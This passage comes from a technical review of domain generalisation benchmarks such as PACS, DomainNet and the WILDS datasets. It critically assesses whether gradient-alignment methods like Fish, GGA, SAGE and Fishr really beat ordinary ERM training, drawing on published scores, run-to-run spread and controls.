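The test sets also mix natural images with renditions. In DomainNet, at least 5% of the images labelled as photographs, clip art, paintings or infographics are natural images labelled as renditions, or the reverse. Accuracy on held-out "clip art" therefore partly measures accuracy on photographs.

A CLIP-based score on PACS or DomainNet thus does not measure generalisation to a style the network has never seen. It can still be useful for comparing ways to fine-tune CLIP, provided they all start from the same weights. A backbone that has learned from sketches is also a sensible choice if the practical aim is to classify sketches.

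### When a benchmark can reward removing a spurious feature

Even when models are not pretrained, a hidden domain may be unsuitable for testing these methods. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that if models with higher accuracy on the training domains also have higher accuracy on the hidden domain, the benchmark cannot reward models for removing spurious features.

Suppose that the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training photographs and that shape alone gives the right answer 75% of the time in every domain. If a model uses the background for a share $w$ of the images and shape for the rest, its accuracy on the training domains is $75+20w$ per cent. Its accuracy on a hidden domain depends on how often the background agrees with the label there:

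- At 80% agreement, hidden-domain accuracy is $75+5w$. Both accuracies rise with $w$, so a model that ignores the background gets the lowest score.
- At 60% agreement, hidden-domain accuracy is $75-15w$. It falls as training-domain accuracy rises, and removing the background feature improves the score.

Models that use a spurious feature can therefore still score higher on a new domain where the feature is less correlated with the label. They lose this advantage only if the feature predicts the label less well than the features a model would use instead.

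On Colored MNIST, only the domain with reversed colours meets this condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding another domain with the usual colours left a large gap between the worst and the median domain, while adding a second domain with reversed colours brought the two much closer. An average over domains can thus depend more on which correlations the designers included than on whether a method ignores colour.

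The argument is weaker when the models also differ in how well they recognise shape. Suppose the background agrees with the label for 95% of the training images and 60% of the hidden ones, and consider four models:

| Accuracy when using shape | Share of images decided by background | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 20% | 67% | 60% |
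| 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 20% | 91% | 84% |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.97, yet removing the background feature from the better shape model raises its hidden-domain accuracy by six points. A strong correlation across very different networks is therefore a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, but the benchmark may still reward invariance. Comparing models of similar quality is more informative.

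On PACS, Cha and colleagues measured accuracy on the training domains and on the hidden domains for ERM and eight general training methods. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised training-domain accuracy from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered hidden-domain accuracy from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD raised both, to 97.7% and 87.1%. Across all nine methods, the correlation between the two accuracies is only about 0.26, so methods with higher accuracy on the training domains were not reliably more accurate on the hidden ones. However, the training-domain accuracies differ by at most 1.1 points, which is too narrow a range to show how the two are related across weaker and stronger networks.

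## Shifts recorded in the field: the WILDS datasets

The shifts in WILDS occur when people put models to use, unlike the shifts between drawing styles in PACS. Koh and colleagues built WILDS with help from experts in each field and chose ten datasets by three criteria. Models trained in the ordinary way had to perform much worse on the test domains than on familiar ones, the split and the metric had to match a real use, and the training data had to come from several labelled domains.

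Because of the first criterion, WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often a change of domain lowers performance. Koh and colleagues left out several real shifts that caused no large drop in performance, including a shift to new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars.

### Five image datasets

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Metric | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photograph (182 species) | 323 cameras | Macro F1 | New cameras |
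| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in a small patch of lymph-node tissue | 5 hospitals | Average accuracy | New hospital |
| RxRx1 | Identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received | 51 experimental batches | Average accuracy | New batches |
| FMoW | Name the building or land use in a satellite image (62 categories) | 16 years × 5 regions | Accuracy in the worst region | New years, familiar regions |
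| PovertyMap | Estimate an area's wealth from a satellite image | 23 countries, urban and rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | New countries, familiar urban–rural split |

The first three datasets are cases of domain generalisation. FMoW and PovertyMap combine it with subpopulation shift, because FMoW scores depend on the worst region and PovertyMap scores on the worse of the urban and rural areas. PovertyMap is strictly a regression task, because models predict a number instead of a class.

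Macro F1 is the mean of the species' F1 scores, so a species with ten test photographs counts as much as one with ten thousand. A species' F1 score is high only if the model finds most of its photographs and rarely labels other animals as that species. Koh and colleagues chose this metric because rare and endangered species matter most to ecologists.

PovertyMap's metric also prevents a model from scoring well just by distinguishing towns from countryside. Suppose that average wealth is 1 in towns and −1 in the countryside, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, and that there are equal numbers of images of both. A model that predicts 1 for every town and −1 for every rural area has an overall correlation of 0.71 with true wealth, although it cannot tell a rich village from a poor one.

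ERM's scores show how much the shifts cost:

| Dataset | Familiar domains | Test domains |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1 | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| FMoW | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 |

For RxRx1, FMoW and PovertyMap, the middle column comes from models whose training data included some images from the test domains. Both columns therefore measure performance on the same kind of image, and the difference is a fair estimate of how much the shift lowers performance. For iWildCam and Camelyon17, the middle column uses new images from the training domains, which could be easier than those from the test domains. This matters little for iWildCam, because Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random, but more for Camelyon17, whose test hospital is the hardest to generalise to, according to Shi and colleagues.

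### Scores and their spread

The table combines results from Koh and colleagues with results for Fish from Shi and colleagues and for Common Gradient Descent from Piratla and colleagues. Fish raises the inner product of the domains' gradients, and Common Gradient Descent favours groups whose updates also help the other groups. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs, not standard errors as in the DomainBed tables. Camelyon17 has ten runs per method, and PovertyMap has five, each with a different split of the countries. Most of the other datasets have three.

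| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM | Fish | Common Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 22.0 ± 0.0 | – |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 74.7 ± 0.07 | 69.4 ± 7.8 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 28.4 ± 0.3 | 8.2 ± 1.1 | – | – |
| FMoW | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 34.6 ± 0.0 | 32.0 ± 2.2 |
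| PovertyMap | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | – | 0.43 ± 0.03 |

Group DRO scores below ERM on all five datasets. It trails by about seven points on iWildCam and RxRx1, far more than the spread between runs, but the other three gaps could be due to chance. Common Gradient Descent scores slightly below ERM and slightly above group DRO on each of the three datasets where Piratla and colleagues tested it, but these differences are all smaller than the spread between runs. CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points on iWildCam, which is more than ERM's standard deviation but, with three runs, falls just short of significance.

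The standard deviations reported for Fish need correcting. The 0.07 for Camelyon17 is probably a fraction, meaning 7 percentage points, because an appendix table gives 6.0 points on an earlier version of the data. If so, Fish's 4.4-point lead over ERM is smaller than either method's standard deviation and about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. The standard deviations of zero for iWildCam and FMoW are also doubtful, because the appendix gives 0.9 and 0.6.

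On iWildCam, Fish scores nine points below ERM, though Shi and colleagues describe its performance there as similar to that of the best method. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because on the earlier version of the data Fish scored 24.2, compared with 25.1 for Shi and colleagues' own ERM runs and 27.8 for the published ones.

Fish achieved its best result on FMoW. On the earlier version, its worst-region accuracy was 34.3 ± 0.6%, compared with 31.7 ± 1.0% for ERM, a lead of nearly four standard errors. ERM had a slightly higher average accuracy over all regions. However, in a separate test of how many domains to use per update, the chosen setting scored only 33.0 ± 1.6%. Shi and colleagues label that figure as average accuracy, but average accuracies on FMoW are above 50%, so it is probably the worst-region score. If so, Fish's lead over ERM would be about half as large.

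Shi and colleagues measured Fish on PovertyMap by overall correlation, so their score does not belong in the table. Fish reached 0.80 ± 0.01 and ERM reached 0.78 ± 0.03, a difference smaller than ERM's spread.

### Choosing a model with one validation hospital

WILDS uses validation domains that are separate from both the training and the test domains. FMoW, for example, has training images from before 2013, validation images from 2013 to 2015 and test images from 2016 onwards. This only works if the validation domains resemble the test domains, and Camelyon17 has just one hospital of each kind. The accuracies on the earlier version of the data are:

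| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.3 ± 2.2% | 59.2 ± 15.1% |
| IRM | 86.2 ± 2.1% | 60.9 ± 15.3% |
| ERM | 84.3 ± 2.1% | 73.3 ± 9.9% |
| Fish | 82.5 ± 1.2% | 79.5 ± 6.0% |

The four methods rank in exactly the opposite order at the test hospital, so a user who compared them on the validation hospital would have picked CORAL, the worst of them at the test hospital. Fish's small performance gap between the two hospitals is weak evidence for Shi and colleagues' interpretation that the method relies on invariant features, because the comparison includes only one validation hospital and one test hospital, and results vary so much between runs.

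*Improving Baselines in the Wild* also found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam. Small changes to the training settings improved the baseline considerably, mainly on FMoW. Choosing settings separately for each metric was also important. An alignment method that beats the standard ERM score on FMoW by two points may therefore not beat a better-tuned ERM.

### Starting Fish from an ERM model

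Shi and colleagues trained Fish from scratch only on PovertyMap. On the other three image datasets, they trained a model with ERM before continuing with Fish. They ran ERM until it converged on iWildCam and FMoW, but stopped it on Camelyon17 after 500 steps, which covered about 5% of the training patches.

The starting point had a large effect:

| ERM training before Fish | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
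|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the data | 79.1 ± 12.3% | 21.7 ± 2.5% | 13.7 ± 0.5 |
| 50% of the data | 64.6 ± 12.3% | 31.0 ± 0.8% | 19.0 ± 0.1 |
| Converged | 63.5 ± 8.2% | 32.7 ± 1.2% | 23.7 ± 0.9 |

On Camelyon17, Fish's test accuracy varies by about 16 points depending on the ERM model it starts from, which is several times its lead over ERM. When it starts from a converged model, Fish scores below ERM. The published reason for stopping ERM early is the table of these test accuracies, so the choice may have benefited from test data. It is also unclear how accurate the early-stopped ERM model already was before Fish began.

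On FMoW and iWildCam, additional ordinary training always helped. Fish also had extra training on both datasets after ERM had converged. This makes the FMoW gain harder to attribute to gradient alignment, and the same procedure with randomly grouped images reached 33.4 ± 1.7%.

### The balance of the groups

Group DRO's failure on WILDS seems odd given its large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA. Piratla and colleagues also ran ERM and group DRO on those datasets, and they report the size ratio of the largest to the smallest training group for each dataset.

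| Dataset | Groups | Size ratio | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Label and background | 62.5 | 61.2% | 85.0% |
| CelebA | Label and gender | 51.6 | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| FMoW | 11, apparently years | 16.0 | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| PovertyMap | 13, apparently countries | 5.9 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | 2.5 | 70.3% | 68.4% |

Group DRO helps when the groups are very unequal in size but not when they are similar. This holds for CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of online comments with a group-size ratio of 74.5, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The datasets also differ in how they are scored, since Waterbirds and CelebA use accuracy on the worst-performing of the groups used in training.

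Group DRO could directly target the worst-region score if its groups were the five regions. This matters on FMoW because the training set has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. In one example from Koh and colleagues, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. However, the number of groups matches the 11 training years. If the groups were years, group DRO minimised the loss of the worst year, which could be an early year with few images from any region. Similarly, PovertyMap's 13 groups match its training countries, while its score depends on the difference between urban and rural areas. These two results are therefore weak evidence of how group DRO performs when its groups match the metric.

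Shi and colleagues treated each combination of year and region as a domain when they ran Fish on FMoW. If each update draws those domains with equal probability, African images get more weight than their share of the data. This rebalancing could explain part of Fish's gain in the worst region, though the result with random groups suggests that it does not explain all of it.

On Camelyon17, the three training hospitals are similar in size and tumours make up half of the patches. ERM is already 93% accurate on new patches from those hospitals, so group DRO has little to correct. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, and group DRO cannot reproduce a new hospital's stain by reweighting the three training hospitals.

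RxRx1 is even more balanced, because each of its 33 training batches has one sample for every treatment. Group DRO still loses seven points. A batch can have a high loss because of its temperature or reagents, and giving it more weight means the model effectively learns each treatment from fewer examples. That would explain the drop, but nobody has confirmed it by measuring the weights. RxRx1 would also be a clean test for Fish, since its training batches do not differ in size or class proportions, but Shi and colleagues did not use it.

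### Many cameras with different animals

Shi and colleagues blame the large number of domains for the failure of domain generalisation methods on iWildCam. Their version of the dataset has 245 training cameras, and each Fish update draws ten of them. The cameras form almost 30,000 pairs, so any two given cameras rarely appear in the same update.

ERM also benefits from many domains, as it did on CdSprites-N. With over 200 backgrounds in training, a network may gain little from memorising any one of them, and a method that penalises differences between cameras has less to correct.

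The number of cameras cannot be the whole explanation, because CORAL also compares domains and has the highest iWildCam score in the table. The animals also differ from camera to camera. The training set averages about 580 photographs per camera, so most cameras will have recorded only a few of the 182 species. A gradient that improves recognition of a rare cat at one camera has no counterpart at cameras the cat never visits. Rewarding gradient agreement therefore favours common animals, even when no spurious feature is involved.

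The scores fit this account. On the earlier version of the data, Fish had slightly higher accuracy than ERM, 63.2% against 63.0%, but lower macro F1. Shi and colleagues conclude that Fish is worse at classifying rare species. Group DRO has the same problem for a different reason, because it sets weights by each camera's loss, not by species. In HyperAI's *Image Classification On Iwildcam2020 Wilds*, a collection of published scores, group DRO has higher accuracy than ERM, 72.7% against 71.6%, but its macro F1 is seven points lower.

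### The highest scores since

WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled images but kept the labelled data and metrics, so its scores remain comparable with those from the previous version. The lists below copy scores from papers that may have used different settings. The newest entries date from July 2024 for Camelyon17, August 2023 for iWildCam and December 2024 for FMoW, all before GGA and SAGE appeared.

On Camelyon17, the top entries in Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* are far above every method in the earlier table:

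| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised vision transformer | 95.4% |
| ContriMix | 94.6% |
| MBDG | 93.3% |
| ERM with targeted augmentation | 92.1% |
| LISA | 77.1% |
| Fish with SDG, an optimisation add-on | 76.2% |

ContriMix combines the tissue of one image with the staining of another. Targeted augmentation alters the features of training images that are known to vary between domains, here the stain. ERM with targeted augmentation gains about 22 points over the original ERM score, compared with four for Fish. Someone who knows what differs between hospitals can therefore build that knowledge into the images and train on them in the ordinary way.

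Hyperparameter tuning may matter as much. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)* lists both ERM and IRM at 90.2% with tuned hyperparameters, and another ERM entry at the usual 70.3%. If the tuning used no images from the test hospital, most of the apparent drop in accuracy from the shift came from poor hyperparameters.

Larger pretrained networks score highest on iWildCam. In Wizwand's list *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, FLYP ranks first with a macro F1 of 46.0. It fine-tunes CLIP with the same kind of objective used to pretrain it. Model Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks, reaches 43.3. ERM with a similarly large vision transformer reaches 41.4, ten points above the original ERM score with a ResNet-50. The best gradient-based entry near the top is CORAL combined with SAND-mask, at 33.9, only 0.6 points above an ERM rerun in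 the same list.

Gradient methods do better on FMoW. In Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW OOD WILDS (test)*, Fish ties for first place at 34.6%, while ERM scores 32.8%. Adding SAND-mask to CORAL raises its score from 31.0% to 33.3%, while adding AND-mask lowers it to 28.0%. In the wider comparison, Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS*, DFR leads with 42.8%, followed by LISA at 35.5%, Fish at 34.6%, ERM at 31.3% and group DRO at 31.1%. DFR retrains only the final layer, usually on held-out data with balanced groups. If that data came from the official validation set, DFR also trained on images from 2013 to 2015, which are closer in time to the test images than the other methods' training images.

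Accuracy has improved much less on RxRx1. The best result in Wizwand's *WILDS-RxRx1* is 31.2%, 1.3 points above the original ERM score. ERM reached 39.8% when its training data included images from the test batches.

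## Whether gradient agreement accounts for the gains

A gradient alignment method can beat ERM for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as smaller steps or more tuning. To attribute the gain to alignment, researchers need to show that the method makes the domains' gradients agree more than ERM does, and that the gain disappears when they remove only the alignment part of the method.

### Similarity within and between domains

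Mansilla and colleagues measured how much gradients differ between domains during ordinary training. They trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome and computed a separate gradient for each image. At each step they used images of a single class, so that differences between classes could not affect the comparison. For every combination of training domains, the average cosine similarity was higher between gradients of images from the same domain than between gradients of images from different domains.

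The average cosine similarity between gradients can be lower across domains than within them and still be positive, so the lower value does not confirm their claim that gradients from different domains conflict. If the average were 0.4 within domains and 0.2 between them, a small step on one domain would still usually help the others. The measurement also cannot show that the part of the gradient that differs between domains is useless in a new domain, as their hypothesis requires.

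The accuracies only partly fit the hypothesis. Agr-Sum sets a parameter's update to zero when the domains' gradients conflict in sign. It raised mean accuracy by 1.9 points on PACS and 1.4 on OfficeHome but gave no gain on VLCS, although all three datasets had the gap in similarity. PCGrad, which removes only the part of one gradient that opposes another, changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points on PACS and OfficeHome. If opposing gradients were the main problem, PCGrad should have helped too. Mansilla and colleagues suggest that its correction may be too mild for the subtle conflicts between domains. Alternatively, Agr-Sum may help by shrinking the updates.

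### How agreement changes during training

Shi and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between gradients on batches from different domains, using CdSprites-N with 15 domains and five WILDS datasets. Fish and ERM trained on the same images, but ERM's were shuffled across domains. At the end of training, the cosine after an update was higher with Fish than with ERM on all six datasets. On most of them, Fish only kept the cosine steady, while ERM's updates often lowered it.

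However, the ERM model moved further than the Fish model in each round. ERM took a full step for every batch, while Fish moved only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance its copy had covered. The published setting for FMoW is $\epsilon=0.01$. If the tracking runs used this setting, ERM moved about 100 times as far per round, and Fish may have kept its gradients aligned partly by changing the model less.

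Higher gradient agreement did not always bring higher accuracy. Fish did not beat the published ERM scores on two of the six WILDS datasets, iWildCam and a set of product reviews. Gradient agreement was tracked on five of the six, including at least one of these two, so it rose on at least one dataset without a gain over ERM.

Ballas and Diou plotted the same kind of cosine for GGA on VLCS. With pretrained weights, the domains' gradients initially pointed in similar directions. Under ERM, the cosine fell along with the training loss. With GGA, it jumped during the search, between steps 100 and 200, and the gradients remained aligned afterwards. The later alignment is more informative than the jump, because only the search selects for a high cosine.

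The fall in cosine similarity between domain gradients under ERM may have little to do with domains. Once a network fits most images, each batch's gradient comes mainly from the few images it still gets wrong, so even the gradients of two batches from the same domain may have little in common. Also tracking the similarity between batches from the same domain, as Mansilla and colleagues did, would show how much of the fall is specific to domains.

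On Colored MNIST, Ramé and colleagues tracked a single network before and after switching on a strong Fishr penalty at epoch 190. The two training domains' gradient variances, losses and curvatures then moved closer together, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose. Under ERM, the differences in variance and curvature kept growing. The timing is good evidence that the penalty changed which features the network used.

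This is weaker evidence that gradients were essential, because all three differences shrank together. With reversed colours, V-REx, whose penalty does not use gradients, achieved about 93% of the gain over ERM that Fishr achieved when applied to all layers.

### Taking the alignment away

The most useful control is Fish with random groups, which keeps the successive steps and the partial update but mixes the domains within each batch. Comparing it with ERM and standard Fish shows how much of Fish's gain over ERM depends on domain labels. The figures are in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies Shi and colleagues report.

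| Dataset | Gain from random groups over ERM | Further gain from domain labels |
|---|---|---|
| CdSprites-N, 10 domains | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| FMoW | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| VLCS | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| PACS | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| OfficeHome | 0.0 | 2.1 |

On the four real datasets, domain labels add 1.1 points on average, but the difference on each dataset is not large compared with the variation between runs. On FMoW, about two thirds of the gain remains without domain labels.

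Even this control changes more than gradient alignment, because the FMoW network contains batch normalisation, which rescales features using the statistics of the current batch. When a batch comes from one domain, the network normalises that domain separately, and this could affect accuracy by itself.

If gradient alignment produced the gains on WILDS, accuracy should also depend on the strength of the inner-product term, which rewards alignment. In Shi and colleagues' tests, changing that strength made little difference to accuracy. A weak reward might be enough to produce the gains, although the theory gives no reason to expect that.

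Reptile, which takes successive steps within one domain, stayed at 50% test accuracy on CdSprites-N regardless of the number of domains. However, its training accuracy was only about 56% with more than 20 domains, so it also failed to learn the training task.

Mansilla and colleagues ran a similar control on PACS, applying gradient surgery to three batches from three domains or to three batches from one randomly chosen domain. Over 20 runs, Agr-Sum and Agr-Rand did better with three domains in three of the four tests. But with batches from a single domain, each update also uses less varied images, which could lower accuracy under any training rule. Three batches that each mix domains at random would be a better comparison.

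### What a difference of 0.3 points can support

On OfficeHome, SAGE scored 87.1% and ERM scored 84.1% in the same comparison. Without the random noise that it scales by gradient disagreement, SAGE scored 86.8%, keeping nine tenths of its lead over ERM.

The last 0.3 points could easily be chance. DomainBed normally tests on about 12,500 OfficeHome images, so the difference amounts to fewer than 40 images in a complete set of tests. With a ResNet-50, ERM's standard error on OfficeHome was 0.3 points over three runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between runs. If SAGE varied as much, detecting a true difference of 0.3 points with 80% probability would take about 44 runs of each version. Results with a CLIP backbone may vary less, but three runs would probably still be too few.

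Even a reliable difference would not show that alignment helps, because random noise unrelated to the domains can also improve a model. The comparison also needs a version with constant noise at the same average level. If that version also scored 87.1%, the disagreement measure would not be improving the score.

### Agreement with the hidden domain

Gradient agreement between training domains is useful only if it extends to the test domain. In the earlier linear example of Colored MNIST, the two training domains' gradients for colour and shape, (−0.30, −0.25) and (−0.40, −0.25), have a cosine of 0.99. The test domain's gradient is (0.40, −0.25), and its cosine with the average training gradient is −0.38. A training step therefore increases the test loss, even though the training gradients agree almost perfectly.

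The one-step generalisation ratio expresses this as a proportion. It divides the expected fall in loss on new data by the expected fall on the training data after one step. If $G$ is the training gradient and $T$ is the gradient on new data, then for a small step it is approximately

$$\frac{G\cdot T}{\|G\|^2}.$$

In the Colored MNIST example, the ratio is −0.0775/0.185, or about −0.42, so the test loss rises by about 0.42 for every 1.0 the training loss falls.

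The ratio is usually defined for new data from the same distribution as the training data, where noise lowers it. If a parameter's batch gradient has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the expected fall in loss is proportional to $\mu^2+s^2$ on the training batch but only to $\mu^2$ on new data. The ratio is therefore 0.5 when $\mu=1$ and $s^2=1$, and 0.8 when $\mu=1$ and $s^2=0.25$.

*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) introduces GENIE, an optimiser that evens out the one-step generalisation ratio across parameters so that a few do not dominate training. It reports higher accuracy than existing optimisers. This does not show that gradient alignment causes the gain, because GENIE also changes how far each parameter moves. A high ratio on the training distribution can also come from a spurious feature that helps in every training batch, as colour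 does here.

### Which failures alignment could address

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the layers that compute features from the final classifier. They then divide the errors in a new domain by cause:

- Underfitting means that the network makes mistakes even on the training domains.
- Inseparability means that no classifier could tell the test classes apart using the network's features.
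- Misalignment means that the features separate the classes in the training and test domains, but no single classifier works for both.
- Classifier non-invariance means that one classifier would work for both, but training found a different one.

Refitting the final classifier with labelled test images helps to distinguish these causes. Suppose a network fits its training domains well but has an error of 40% in the test domain. Refitting the classifier on test images alone reduces the error to 10%, while refitting it on training and test images together reduces it to 15%. Inseparable features then account for 10 points of the original error, misalignment for 5 and the choice of classifier for 25.

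An alignment penalty could most directly reduce the last 25 points by discouraging a classifier that works well on only some domains. It could also reduce misalignment if it changes the features, but that change would be based only on the training domains. It cannot supply information that the features lack, and a strong penalty can make underfitting worse.

Galstyan and colleagues found that the largest source of error varied with the method, dataset, penalty strength and training length. On Colored MNIST, most methods failed because they became invariant only across the training domains. On Camelyon17, invariance made the features less useful in the unseen domain, so a closer match between training domains can come with a worse result at a new hospital.

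### Rival explanations and their controls

With the FMoW settings, one Fish update moves the model about 1% as far as five ERM steps. Fish also starts from a converged ERM model in this setup, so some of its gain may come from fine-tuning with very small steps. Continuing ERM on the same images at 1% of ERM's original learning rate would test this.

Sign masks also make parameters move less. Suppose a parameter's gradient never changes, but a mask lets it through at random on a quarter of the steps. Adam, the optimiser that Mansilla and colleagues used, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The average gradient falls to a quarter and the square root to a half, so the parameter moves half as far per step. All their methods had the same learning rate, so it was not adjusted to offset the smaller steps. A random mask that blocks as many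 updates as Agr-Sum would separate the effect of smaller steps from the effect of sign agreement.

Penalties, masks and noise can all regularise a network, keeping it from fitting its training data too closely. In GGA's search, each random change has a standard deviation of about 0.00003 per parameter when $\rho=0.00005$. This is close to the learning rate on PACS, so one accepted change is about as large as an ordinary Adam step.

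The sensitivity tests by Ballas and Diou do not show what causes the gains, because changing $\rho$ alters both the amount of noise and the range of the search. Their main experiments do not include a version that accepts random changes at the same rate as GGA, with the same limit on the loss, but ignores gradient similarity. If that version performed as well as GGA, the similarity test would be unnecessary.

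Regularisation is a less convincing explanation when a spurious feature dominates. A strong weight penalty made ERM much less accurate on the worst group in Waterbirds, so regularisation is unlikely to explain the large gains on Colored MNIST or CdSprites-N.

A new method usually has extra settings to tune, and trying several values can raise its best score even if the settings have no effect. If the scores for five values differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, choosing the best by test accuracy adds about 0.6 points on average. The schedule for GGA's search varied by dataset, with the search running at steps 100 to 200 on VLCS, 500 to 600 on TerraIncognita, and in two separate periods on PACS. Fixing the schedule on one dataset before testing on the others, and giving ERM as many trials and as much computation, would remove this advantage.

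Flatter solutions could also explain the gains. Fish's partial updates resemble weight averaging, and GGA's limit on the loss may favour regions where random changes to the weights do little harm. Adding GGA's search to SAGM, which already seeks flat minima, did not improve on SAGM's published score, which would make sense if both methods gained from flatness.

Flatness cannot explain Fishr's success on Colored MNIST, where ERM found the flatter minimum. A useful test on real images would compare models with equal training loss and flatness but different gradient agreement. If accuracy in the held-out domain rose with agreement, flatness would not be the reason.
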